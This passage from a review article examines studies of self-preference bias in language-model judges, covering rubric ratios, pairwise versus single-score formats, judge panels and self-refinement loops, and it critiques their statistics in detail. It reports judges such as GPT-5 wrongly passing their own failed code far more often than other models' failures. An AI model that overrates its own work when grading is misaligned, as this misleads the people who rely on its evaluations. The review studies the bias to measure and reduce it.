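Roytburg and colleagues reply that their matching works well on average. Judges' win rates correlate with those of their stand-ins at 0.85, and the two rates are close to equal. Excluding stand-ins from the judge's own family made little difference, as did changing the number of stand-ins per question. They also consider the two checks in the table above consistent with their main results.

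The check with the two closest stand-ins seems less reassuring to me than that, if one looks at the large judges.

In this check, Qwen2.5-32B's excess falls from 11.6 points to 3.9 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 4.4 to 2.1, and neither is then distinguishable from zero. Only Qwen2.5-72B's excess, at 7.9 points, remains about twice its standard error. Poor matching may explain the other two models' original excesses, but the check doesn't show that it does, because the standard errors are also larger.

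On open-ended tasks, models supply the labels. Roytburg and colleagues argue that these labels are free of self-preference because the labelling models are neither judges nor stand-ins. They also report that each panel member agrees well with the majority (κ between 0.77 and 0.84), but this agreement is partly automatic because each member's vote helps form the majority. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work.

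Random labelling errors would also matter, because they wouldn't cancel in the subtraction. Suppose a panel mislabels 15% of pairs. If a strong judge's answers are truly better than the rival's in 60% of pairs, the panel records 43 losses for the judge in every 100 pairs, and 9 of those (21%) are really wins. For a stand-in whose answers are better in only 20% of pairs, 4% of recorded losses are really wins. A fair judge would then give more votes to its own answers labelled as losing than to the stand-in's. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-3.1-70B as the rival, the excess rises from −0.2 points for the smallest Qwen model to 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Either growing self-preference or label errors of this kind would explain that rise.

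Sample size is a problem mainly in maths. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20.0 points is based on 20 cases, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 30 points. The excess also ranges from 4.9 points against one rival to 38.8 against another.

The large samples have a different weakness, which is that they reuse questions. The smallest Qwen model has 1,476 cases on AlpacaEval against a single rival, but Chen, Wang and colleagues' set contains only 500 questions, so the same questions must appear several times, probably once for each stand-in. If the t-test treats these cases as independent, it overstates the significance of the results. This matters most for small excesses, such as the 3.1 and 3.2 points for two judges in translation.

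### Reasoning prompts and uncertain votes

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the swap with five judges that reasoned step by step before voting. In maths, the average excess rose from 2.1 points to 8.5. Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4 and Qwen2.5-7B from 9.4 to 18.9. On factual questions the average fell from 12.8 points to 2.7, and in code it fell from 4.8 to 2.1.

This is nearly the reverse of what Chen, Wei and colleagues found with raw harmful rates, where reasoning helped least on facts. The two measures can change differently because reasoning may help a judge find mistakes in everyone's answers, which lowers the harmful rate without changing the excess. On factual questions, the excess fell with reasoning for all five judges. Roytburg and colleagues describe self-preference on these questions as rising with reasoning, but only the raw votes rose, and only for four of the five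 judges. The comparison between judging with and without reasoning is rough because the numbers of cases are very different (66 without reasoning and 765 with it for Qwen2.5-32B on facts).

Their last analysis concerns how uncertain the judges were. They use Shannon entropy, which for a preference p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the judge splits its vote evenly and 0 when it is certain. Across experiments, a judge's entropy on its own losing answers correlated strongly (0.85) with its entropy on stand-ins' losing answers. Roytburg and colleagues argue that if confidence stays the same when the judge's own answer is replaced, self-preference probably doesn't cause the uncertainty.

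That supports the idea that some questions leave a judge unsure regardless of who wrote the answers, but it can't rule out a preference, because entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge favours. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 0.7 and a stand-in's 0.3 in separate comparisons, the entropy is 0.88 both times, despite an excess of 40 points. In 41 of 56 experiments, judges tended to be less certain on questions they had failed than on questions they had got right. Yet the size of this gap correlated only weakly with harmful self-preference (0.25), so this uncertainty explains little of why some judges vote for their own losing answers more than others do.

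### Which results survive

The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-72B, which had a significant excess in maths, facts and code and kept an excess in both checks on the stand-ins. It is next strongest for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, mostly because of factual questions. In open-ended work, Gemma-2-9B had an excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval, and all three judges tested on truthfulness had excesses of 9 to 12 points, though these results depend on the panel's labels. Guessing would explain the results for most judges with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

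The newest judge in the re-run studies, Llama-4-Scout, dates from April 2025 and still showed an excess self-preference of 6.5 points in reading. DeepSeek-V3 favoured itself in Mahbub and Feng's original test, but the re-run used it only as a rival, not as a judge, so that earlier result remains unchecked.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts for IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. When the program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that an edit fixed it, the model had to accept or reject the edit. The models showed little or no extra resistance to corrections of their own writing. A broken instruction is probably easier to recognise than a false belief, so these judges had less reason to err.

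In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, by contrast, all eight judges favoured their own answers, including those whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

Judge error could produce a gap of that size, but only in an extreme case. Suppose the four best models rank all eight answers perfectly and the other four rank them at random. The accurate judges would give their own answers an average rank of 2.5, while the other seven judges of each answer, four of them guessing, would give those answers an average of 3.64. The guessing judges would give their own answers an average rank of 4.5, while the other seven would give them 5.64. Both groups would then appear to favour their own answers by 1.14 places. It's hard to believe that half of a group of 2026 models,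 GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 among them, ranks medical answers at random. Differences in medical belief could produce the gap more easily, since a judge that ranks answers consistently by its own beliefs will tend to put its own answer, which reflects them, near the top.

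## Pairwise comparison, single scores and rubrics

Most of the results so far come from judges that saw two answers side by side. A judge may favour itself more or less when it sees one answer at a time, and Panickssery and colleagues tested this by using both formats on their news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated each summary from 1 to 5 without seeing another. To put these ratings on the same scale as the pairwise preferences, the researchers divided a judge's rating of its own summary by the sum of its ratings of that summary and the other one, so equal ratings give 0.5.

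Llama 2 rated all sources about equally (0.499 to 0.502). GPT-4 rated its own summaries above those from every other source (0.51 to 0.60 on XSUM and 0.52 to 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail). GPT-3.5 rated its own summaries clearly above only the human-written ones (0.528 on XSUM and 0.516 on CNN/DailyMail), and it rated GPT-4's slightly above its own on both.

These values are much smaller than GPT-4's pairwise average of 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail, but the two scales aren't really comparable. A judge that always gives its own summary 4.2 and the rival's 4.0 gets a value of only 0.512, yet it might choose its own summary every time in a pairwise comparison. Even a judge that gave itself 5 and everyone else 1 would reach only 0.83. GPT-4's highest value, 0.596 against the human summaries on XSUM, corresponds to a gap such as 4.4 against 3.0, which is large on a five-point scale. So the experiment shows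 that GPT-4 still preferred its own summaries after the change of format, but not how much of that preference remained.

### Twelve judges and one ratio

A better comparison of formats needs gold labels and a measure that works for every format. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides both. Twelve models served as both generators and judges: three sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. All date from 2025, so newer models have replaced most of them, but they are much closer to current judges than the models in the earlier studies.

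The measure starts from the overestimation rate. With rubrics, this is the share of the criteria an answer fails that the judge wrongly marks as met. A high rate for the judge's own answers isn't enough to show bias, because the judge may be lenient with everyone. Pombal and colleagues therefore divide:

ratio = overestimation rate for own answers ÷ average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers.

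"Unrelated" models are those outside the judge's own family. Suppose a judge's own answers fail 50 criteria and it wrongly passes 20 of them, a rate of 0.40. Three unrelated models fail 100, 200 and 80 criteria, and the judge wrongly passes 20, 60 and 20 of them. Those rates are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, which average 0.25, so the ratio is 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6. The judge is 60% more likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models. A judge that overlooked 80% of every model's failures, including its own, would have a ratio of 1 despite being useless.

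The idea resembles the swap in Roytburg and colleagues' control, but unlike the swap, the basic ratio doesn't match answers to the same question.

### Pairs did worse on IFEval

Pombal and colleagues compared four judging formats on the 541 prompts of IFEval, which contain checkable instructions such as "no commas". In the first format, the judge saw an answer with one criterion and said whether the answer met it. In the second, it saw all the criteria at once and gave a verdict on each. In the third, it gave the answer a single score, the fraction of criteria met, such as 2/3. In the fourth, it saw two answers with the criteria and chose the better answer or a tie. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting choices counted as a tie. All four formats used the same criteria and differed only in how the judge had to apply them.

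To compare pairwise judging with the other formats, Pombal and colleagues adapted the overestimation rate to whole answers. They counted how often the judge gave a model a win or a tie in comparisons it should have lost. By this measure, self-preference was markedly stronger in pairwise comparisons than with single scores or rubrics, which were about equal. Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all at once. The researchers suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to explain away a failure in its own answer.

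To save money, the researchers ran GPT-5 and the two Claude models only with one criterion at a time, so the finding about pairs rests on nine open-weight judges. This gap matters because GPT-5 had the highest ratio of any judge with rubrics, and nobody knows how it would have judged pairs.

### Why a pair might make it worse

Pombal and colleagues think a judge can more easily identify and favour its own answer when it also sees a rival's. Panickssery and colleagues did find that models recognised their own summaries less well when they saw them singly. But a simpler explanation, which doesn't require recognition, is that small differences in style can decide the result when a judge compares two answers.

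Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how much style affects judgments in each format. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had another model rewrite the answer the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its factual content. When the four judges (two Llama and two Qwen models) compared the answers side by side, they switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time. When they scored the answers separately, the rewritten one moved ahead of the other only about 9% of the time. *The Comparative Trap*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), had already reported that pairwise comparison strengthens judges' bias toward long answers and an authoritative tone.

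Tripathi and colleagues tested whether single scores, which have low sensitivity to style, are still sensitive to quality. They used answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. Making these answers more assertive sharply reduced accuracy in pairwise comparisons, especially when they broke only one or two instructions, but hardly affected accuracy with single scores.

They also created pairs in which both answers followed all the instructions. When judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, depending on the judge. When the same judges saw the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties.

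None of this tests self-preference directly, but it suggests how the format could raise Pombal and colleagues' ratio without changing a judge's preferences. Suppose a judge misses the broken instruction in 80 of every 100 answers that should lose. With rubrics, it gives those 80 answers the same marks as their rivals, whoever wrote them. The overestimation rate is 0.8 for its own answers and for other models' answers, so the ratio is 1. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that rates two answers as following the instructions equally well can still pick the one it prefers. If it picks the answer that should lose in 60 of the 80 cases when that answer is its own, and in 40 of the 80 when it is an unrelated model's, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio is 1.5.

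The rubric results fit the first half of this example. When judges using rubrics overestimated their own answers, 88% to 98% of the mistakes turned a loss into a tie, and the rest turned it into a win. If the second half also holds, self-preference in pairwise comparisons is partly a preference for a style.

Pairwise comparison also has advantages. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a 2025 paper on how to extract verdicts from judges, cites earlier work in which pairwise verdicts agreed better with human verdicts and judges giving single scores were more easily fooled by answers designed to trick them. Jeong and colleagues tried to combine the formats by having the judge reason about each answer separately before comparing them. This reduced the effect of style on the judge's verdicts for a set of deliberately misleading answers, and it beat single scoring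 on MT-Bench.

### Rubric results on three benchmarks

Rubrics have become common since 2025, and Pombal and colleagues devote most of their study to them. Besides IFEval, they used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark in which each test a program must pass is a criterion, and HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. IFEval and LiveCodeBench have objective gold labels, but HealthBench doesn't, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

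The table gives the ratios for all twelve judges. For LiveCodeBench it also gives the two rates behind each ratio.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | Own failures wrongly passed (LiveCodeBench) | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed (LiveCodeBench) | HealthBench ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 59.7% | 61.5% | 1.03 |
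| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 1.12 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 1.54 |
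| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 0.93 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios are above 1, which Pombal and colleagues take as evidence that objective criteria don't prevent self-preference. The individual results are weaker than that count suggests. Among the largest judges from the five families, only Gemma 27B and Qwen 235B have 95% confidence intervals that exclude 1. The claim that judges can be up to 50% more likely to wrongly pass their own failed outputs comes from GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, which has a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. That ratio is based on 7 wrong passes among only 32 failures, and two fewer wrong passes would have lowered it to 1.05.

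The IFEval ratios also have little room to rise. Gemma 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures. It passed 98.6% of them, which gives a ratio of 1.03. This is almost no evidence about whether such a judge is fair, because it rarely detects any failure.

### How GPT-5 reached 20.15

On LiveCodeBench the problem is the opposite, since GPT-5 almost never passes another model's failure. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed (38.0%), but only 252 of the 17,722 that unrelated models' programs failed. The average rate for those models is 1.9%, so the ratio is about 20.

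Claude Haiku also wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures, but its ratio is 1.71 because it passed 22.3% of unrelated models' failures too. Llama 4 Scout passed 79.2% of its own failures and has a ratio of only 1.17. A very accurate judge can therefore have a very large ratio despite making few mistakes, while a poor judge that wrongly passes far more of its own failures can have a ratio near 1. If GPT-5 had passed 19% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio would have been 2, even if it had judged its own programs exactly as it did.

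Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them makes the results less dramatic, though GPT-5 still comes first. It passed its own failures 36 percentage points more often than unrelated ones. The next largest gap is Maverick's, at 20 points, and Claude Sonnet's is 13. Qwen 235B's gap is slightly negative. Its ratio is 0.83, with a confidence interval (0.62 to 1.07) that includes 1.

The effect on GPT-5's overall score would be small, because its programs rarely fail. They passed 94.2% of about 5,800 tests. If GPT-5 marked its own work and its only mistakes were those 128 wrong passes, its score would rise to 96.4%. That could still matter when the leading models are two points apart.

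A judge can become more accurate and look more biased at the same time, as Claude Sonnet did on IFEval. When its reasoning effort was changed from the default to low, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to 1.56. At high effort, the figures were 92% and 1.63. The most likely explanation is that reasoning helped it catch other models' failures more than its own. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every setting, with wide confidence intervals.

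### Are a strong model's own failures just harder to spot?

A strong model's failures may be subtler than those of the models it is compared with, as in Roytburg and colleagues' control. Pombal and colleagues measured each program's difficulty by the twelve judges' average accuracy in marking it. Of the tests GPT-5 failed, 65% came from programs on which average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 4B.

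They then calculated the ratio separately for answers of similar difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 for programs with average accuracy between 50% and 60%, 14.7 for those between 60% and 70%, and 7.4 for those between 70% and 80%. On HealthBench, it was between 1.3 and 1.8 in all the groups with many answers. Difficulty therefore explains some, but far from all, of the figure of 20.

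A stricter check compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the tests that both failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 235B. The samples were small (209 to 247 tests), but the confidence intervals all had lower bounds of at least 3.1. On HealthBench, the same check gave ratios between 1.3 and 1.5.

Matching changed the result more for other judges. When the researchers compared judges only with models of similar quality on HealthBench, Qwen 235B's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.95 and Gemma 27B's from 1.10 to 1.03. Gemma 4B's rose from 1.16 to 1.35, and Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. Whether a ratio in the main table is slightly above or below 1 can therefore depend on which models the judge is compared with.

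These checks don't rule out that GPT-5 favors its own programs because it wrongly believes they are correct. It may misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it marks one. That could help explain why its ratio was much lower on IFEval, where there is less to misread.

### Points gained on HealthBench

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each judge's final scores for the models, out of 100, differed from the panel's. They subtracted each judge's average deviation, so a judge that raised all models' scores equally would show no deviation. After this adjustment, GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points above the panel's, and Gemma 4B's was 10.9 points above.

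Gemma 4B's figure probably overstates its favouritism. It is a lenient judge, and subtracting its average leniency doesn't fully correct for this, because weak models have more failures that it can wrongly pass. Suppose a judge wrongly passes half of every model's failures. A model that fails 40% of equally weighted criteria gains 20 points, and one that fails 20% gains 10. Subtracting the average gain of 15 leaves the weak model with an apparent bonus of 5 and the strong one with an apparent penalty of 5, although the judge treated both alike. Gemma 4B was one of the weaker generators, and five of the six other Gemma, Llama and smaller Qwen judges also gave it between 3 and 4.4 extra points, while the sixth gave it 4.9. Its ratio of 1.16 is a better guide because it compares failures with failures.

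GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain in this way because GPT-5 was a strict judge. But other strict judges also gave its answers a bonus, 1.9 points from Claude Sonnet and 1.0 from Claude Haiku, so the part specific to GPT-5 may be closer to 3 points than to 4.6.

The Llama judges showed no self-preference on HealthBench. Maverick's deviation for its own answers was close to zero. Scout gave itself 2.6 extra points, but several unrelated judges gave Scout more. Both Llama ratios were well below 1.

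The panel may hide some bias because each family had a member in it. When the researchers removed a judge's family from the panel that supplied its gold labels, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The other ratios barely changed. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, so it appeared fair partly because its own votes helped determine the gold labels.

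### Which criteria are most affected

Some HealthBench criteria describe faults, such as giving inaccurate information, and an answer that meets one loses points. Judges favoured their own answers slightly more on these negative criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge may be more reluctant to penalise its own answer than to withhold credit from it.

Topic made a larger difference. In a regression that accounted for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty, self-preference was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals, global health, communication and complex responses. The odds of overestimation on emergency referrals rose by a further factor of 2.2 when the answer was the judge's own. The estimate for communication was larger, at 6.5, but its interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Judgements about when to send someone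 to hospital depend partly on how cautious one thinks a doctor should be, and a model that wrote a less cautious answer will probably also score such answers generously.

The evidence about criterion length is less consistent. A simple breakdown showed more self-preference on very short and very long criteria than on medium ones, and Pombal and colleagues base advice to benchmark designers on this pattern. The regression showed no special effect of length on how judges treated their own answers, but it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of length and could have missed a U-shaped effect, so it remains unclear whether length matters.

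### How much a panel helps

The usual remedy for a biased judge is to add other judges. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of Gemma 27B, Maverick, Qwen 235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and calculated the panel's ratio for each member's answers.

| Member | IFEval: alone | IFEval: panel | LiveCodeBench: alone | LiveCodeBench: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
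| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On LiveCodeBench, the panel significantly lowered the ratio for every member except Qwen 235B. On IFEval, most ratios fell, but none of the changes was significant on its own.

The panel's remaining ratio of 4.18 for GPT-5 could arise without self-preference. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, and its failures are hard for anyone to spot, so even an unbiased panel would pass them more often than the average failure. Likewise, the ratios for Gemma and Maverick are below 0.5 because their failures are often obvious, not because the panel is biased against them.

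A majority vote corrects fewer errors when judges make the same mistakes. On tests and instructions that every generator failed, the correct verdict is always "fail", so judges can agree more than chance would predict only if they wrongly pass the same items. The five judges' agreement exceeded chance on both benchmarks, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

Pombal and colleagues also looked for the best kind of panel by analysing all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges, but they averaged the members' individual ratios instead of using the ratio produced by the panel's vote. So their result, that panels of more accurate judges have higher ratios, mostly repeats the finding that accurate judges have higher ratios, and doesn't show which panels reduce bias. More practically, they found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagree lowers self-preference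 on IFEval, though this may also remove the hard criteria that separate strong models.

The way a benchmark combines its judges also affects how much one judge's self-preference changes the results. In the office-work benchmark AA-Briefcase, one member of a three-judge panel decides each verdict. Suppose one judge wrongly passes 38% of its own failures, the other two each pass 2% of them, and all three pass 2% of an unrelated model's failures. If the judges take turns, 14% of the first model's failures pass, which is 7 times the unrelated model's rate. If they vote and their errors are independent, about 1.5% pass, though shared errors would raise that figure. Voting would cut the unrelated model's rate by a larger factor, to about 0.1%, so the ratio would rise to about 13.

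## Differences between models and between tasks

Changing the judge can alter the result as much as changing the format, and the earliest studies disagreed about whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 shows more self-preference. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo et al., 2023) found less in GPT-4, while Panickssery and colleagues found more in GPT-4 a year later.

The two tests differed in task and in the competitors each judge faced. Koo and colleagues collected answers to 50 questions from 16 models and showed the judges two answers at a time. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which applied the same benchmark to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gives a total of 12,000 verdicts per bias, which matches comparing every pair of models on every question in both orders. A judge's own answers were therefore compared with those of 15 other models. In the other study,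 the judge's news summaries were compared with those of two other models and of human writers. Neither comparison had gold labels, so the change of task and competitors could reverse the ranking of the two judges without any change in bias.

GPT-3.5 also changed its verdict on the news summaries much more often than GPT-4 when their order was swapped. Among the XSUM verdicts that did not change, the two models favored their own summaries at nearly the same rate, 72% for GPT-3.5 and 77% for GPT-4. On CNN/DailyMail the gap remained, with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 96% for GPT-4.

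### Twenty judges on answers with equal scores

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality without human labels. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two models outside the group, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with their estimate of at least $5,000 for human graders.

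Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline from pairs in which it had written neither answer:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer twice − share in which it chooses a pre-selected answer by another model twice.

They also gave each judge 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points, to test whether it could recognise a clearly better answer. They considered a judge competent if it got at least 80% right.

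| Judge | Chose own answer twice | Baseline | Bias | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | 0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | 0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | 0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.476 | 0.352 | 0.124 | 85% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.499 | 0.399 | 0.100 | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.510 | 0.415 | 0.095 | 52% |
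| Qwen3-235B | 0.504 | 0.415 | 0.090 | 86% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | 0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0.314 | 0.357 | −0.043 | 85% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.030 | 0.082 | −0.052 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.008 | 0.105 | −0.097 | 55% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
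| Kimi-Dev-72B | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.117 | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant bias either way. Of the 13 that passed the competence test, six had a bias above 0.08 and four had a bias below −0.08. Yang and colleagues call the six "Machiavellian judges", although the test does not show that these models act strategically.

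The baseline corrects for judges that choose answers by their position. If either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the pre-selected one, the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the same answer in both orders. Llama-3.2-3B's baseline of 0.007 means it changed its choice with the order almost every time, so its bias of nearly zero is not evidence of fairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same answer in both orders in about 84% of pairs. If it was equally consistent when judging its own answers, it chose the rival's answer in both orders in about 65% of pairs and its own in 19%.

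Contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue, the subtraction can't also remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers or a certain style, because the baseline stays the same whichever answer the judge's taste leads it to choose. Suppose a judge always picks bullet-pointed answers and is the only model that writes them. It chooses its own answer in every pair, and its baseline can't exceed 0.5, so its measured bias is at least 0.5, even though it would have chosen a bullet-pointed answer from any model.

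The 20 scores average only 0.017. If the judges shared a taste and none of them favoured itself, the average should be near zero, because models that happen to write to that taste would get positive scores and the others negative ones. Ruling this out for LongCat would require checking whether the other judges also choose LongCat's answers in the same pairs. Ansari and colleagues made a similar check in their medical test.

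The answers in a pair may also differ in quality despite equal scores. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by an average of 0.54 points when marking the same answer, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the scores on 79.8% of pairs, mostly difficult ones. When scores are this noisy, a strong model's answer will tend to be better than a weak model's answer with the same score. This would raise the measured bias of strong models and lower that of weak ones. The effect can't explain the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answers scored well.

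Some results of the competence test are hard to believe. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both capable reasoning models, recognised the clearly better answer at about the rate expected from chance. The prompt required a single-letter reply, which may have interfered with how these models normally work. Their low baselines also limit how negative their bias scores can be. Kimi-K2-Thinking's score of −0.102 is almost the lowest it could have received.

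Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a judge's bias and the quality of its answers. Based on the figures in the table, the correlation between bias and accuracy on clear pairs is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 20 models. This supports their conclusion that a more capable judge isn't necessarily fairer, but not the stronger claim in their introduction that more capable models often have a larger bias.

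When the judge had to pick a winner on each of the five qualities, with the majority deciding, the bias fell by an average of 31.5% across the four judges tested. Most of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

### Translation, constrained writing and maths

Yang and colleagues report that judges favoured themselves most often in text generation and most strongly in explanations, but their figures for individual tasks are too inconsistent to rely on. Gemma-3-27B's bias in text generation is −0.12 in one table and 0.117 in another. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores at least 0.33 on all three main tasks in both tables but only 0.124 overall, which is impossible because those tasks supplied 86 of the 100 questions. However, both tables show LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2 favouring themselves on all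 three tasks.

An older study, *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), shows the effect of the task more clearly, although it uses a different measure. It calculates how far a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE in a loop in which the model writes something, criticises it and rewrites it, and keeps the new version only if the model scores it higher than the old one.

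The models translated Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. They marked each translation by deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, up to a total of 25. The true score came from BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. In constrained writing, the model had to use about 30 given words in one text, and a program checked whether any were missing. In maths, the program compared the final answer with the known one.

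In translation, GPT-4 and Gemini overrated themselves less than GPT-3.5 and the open models did. In constrained writing, GPT-4 at first overrated itself more than GPT-3.5 did. About 40% of GPT-4's first texts contained every required word, against about 2% of GPT-3.5's, so GPT-4's failed texts usually lacked only a few words and the failures were harder to notice. When GPT-3.5 reached about 20% after several rounds of revision, it also began to overrate itself more. The model that overrates itself more can therefore differ between tasks, because the stronger model's mistakes are easier to notice in some tasks than in others.

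Xu and colleagues mostly had models rate only their own work, so their measure can't distinguish self-preference from general leniency. In a check by one human rater, GPT-4 overrated its translations from Yoruba by 8.1 points out of 25, but a model that reads Yoruba poorly will miss errors in any translation, including its own.

One experiment comes closer to testing self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini each scored 100 translations by another system, Madlad400, then paraphrased them in their own style and scored the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. All three models rated the paraphrases more generously relative to their true quality, which was mostly lower than that of the originals. The models may have favored their own wording, or the smoother wording may have made errors harder to find.

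The overrating also grew with each round of rewriting, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the loop amplifies the bias. GPT-4's excess in the human check rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points after ten rounds. But selection would produce some growth even if the model did not favour its own outputs. If a model's scores contain random errors, the version it scores highest will tend to have a large error in its favour. If all versions are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scored of four versions will be overrated by about 5 points on average, and the best of 32 by about 10. Xu and colleagues saw a rise of this kind when Llama 2 chose among its own translations, with an excess of 8.75 points for one candidate and 20.9 for 32. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains a model on outputs it has chosen itself.

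### Judges of image descriptions

Results are more uniform for judges that can read images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama and colleagues had 12 such models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions in the prompt and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

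The researchers first put all the judges' ratings on a common scale so that generous and strict judges could be compared. Then, for each model's captions, they calculated how many standard deviations the model's own rating was above the average rating from all 12 judges. Writing good captions doesn't by itself increase this difference, because every judge rates the same captions.

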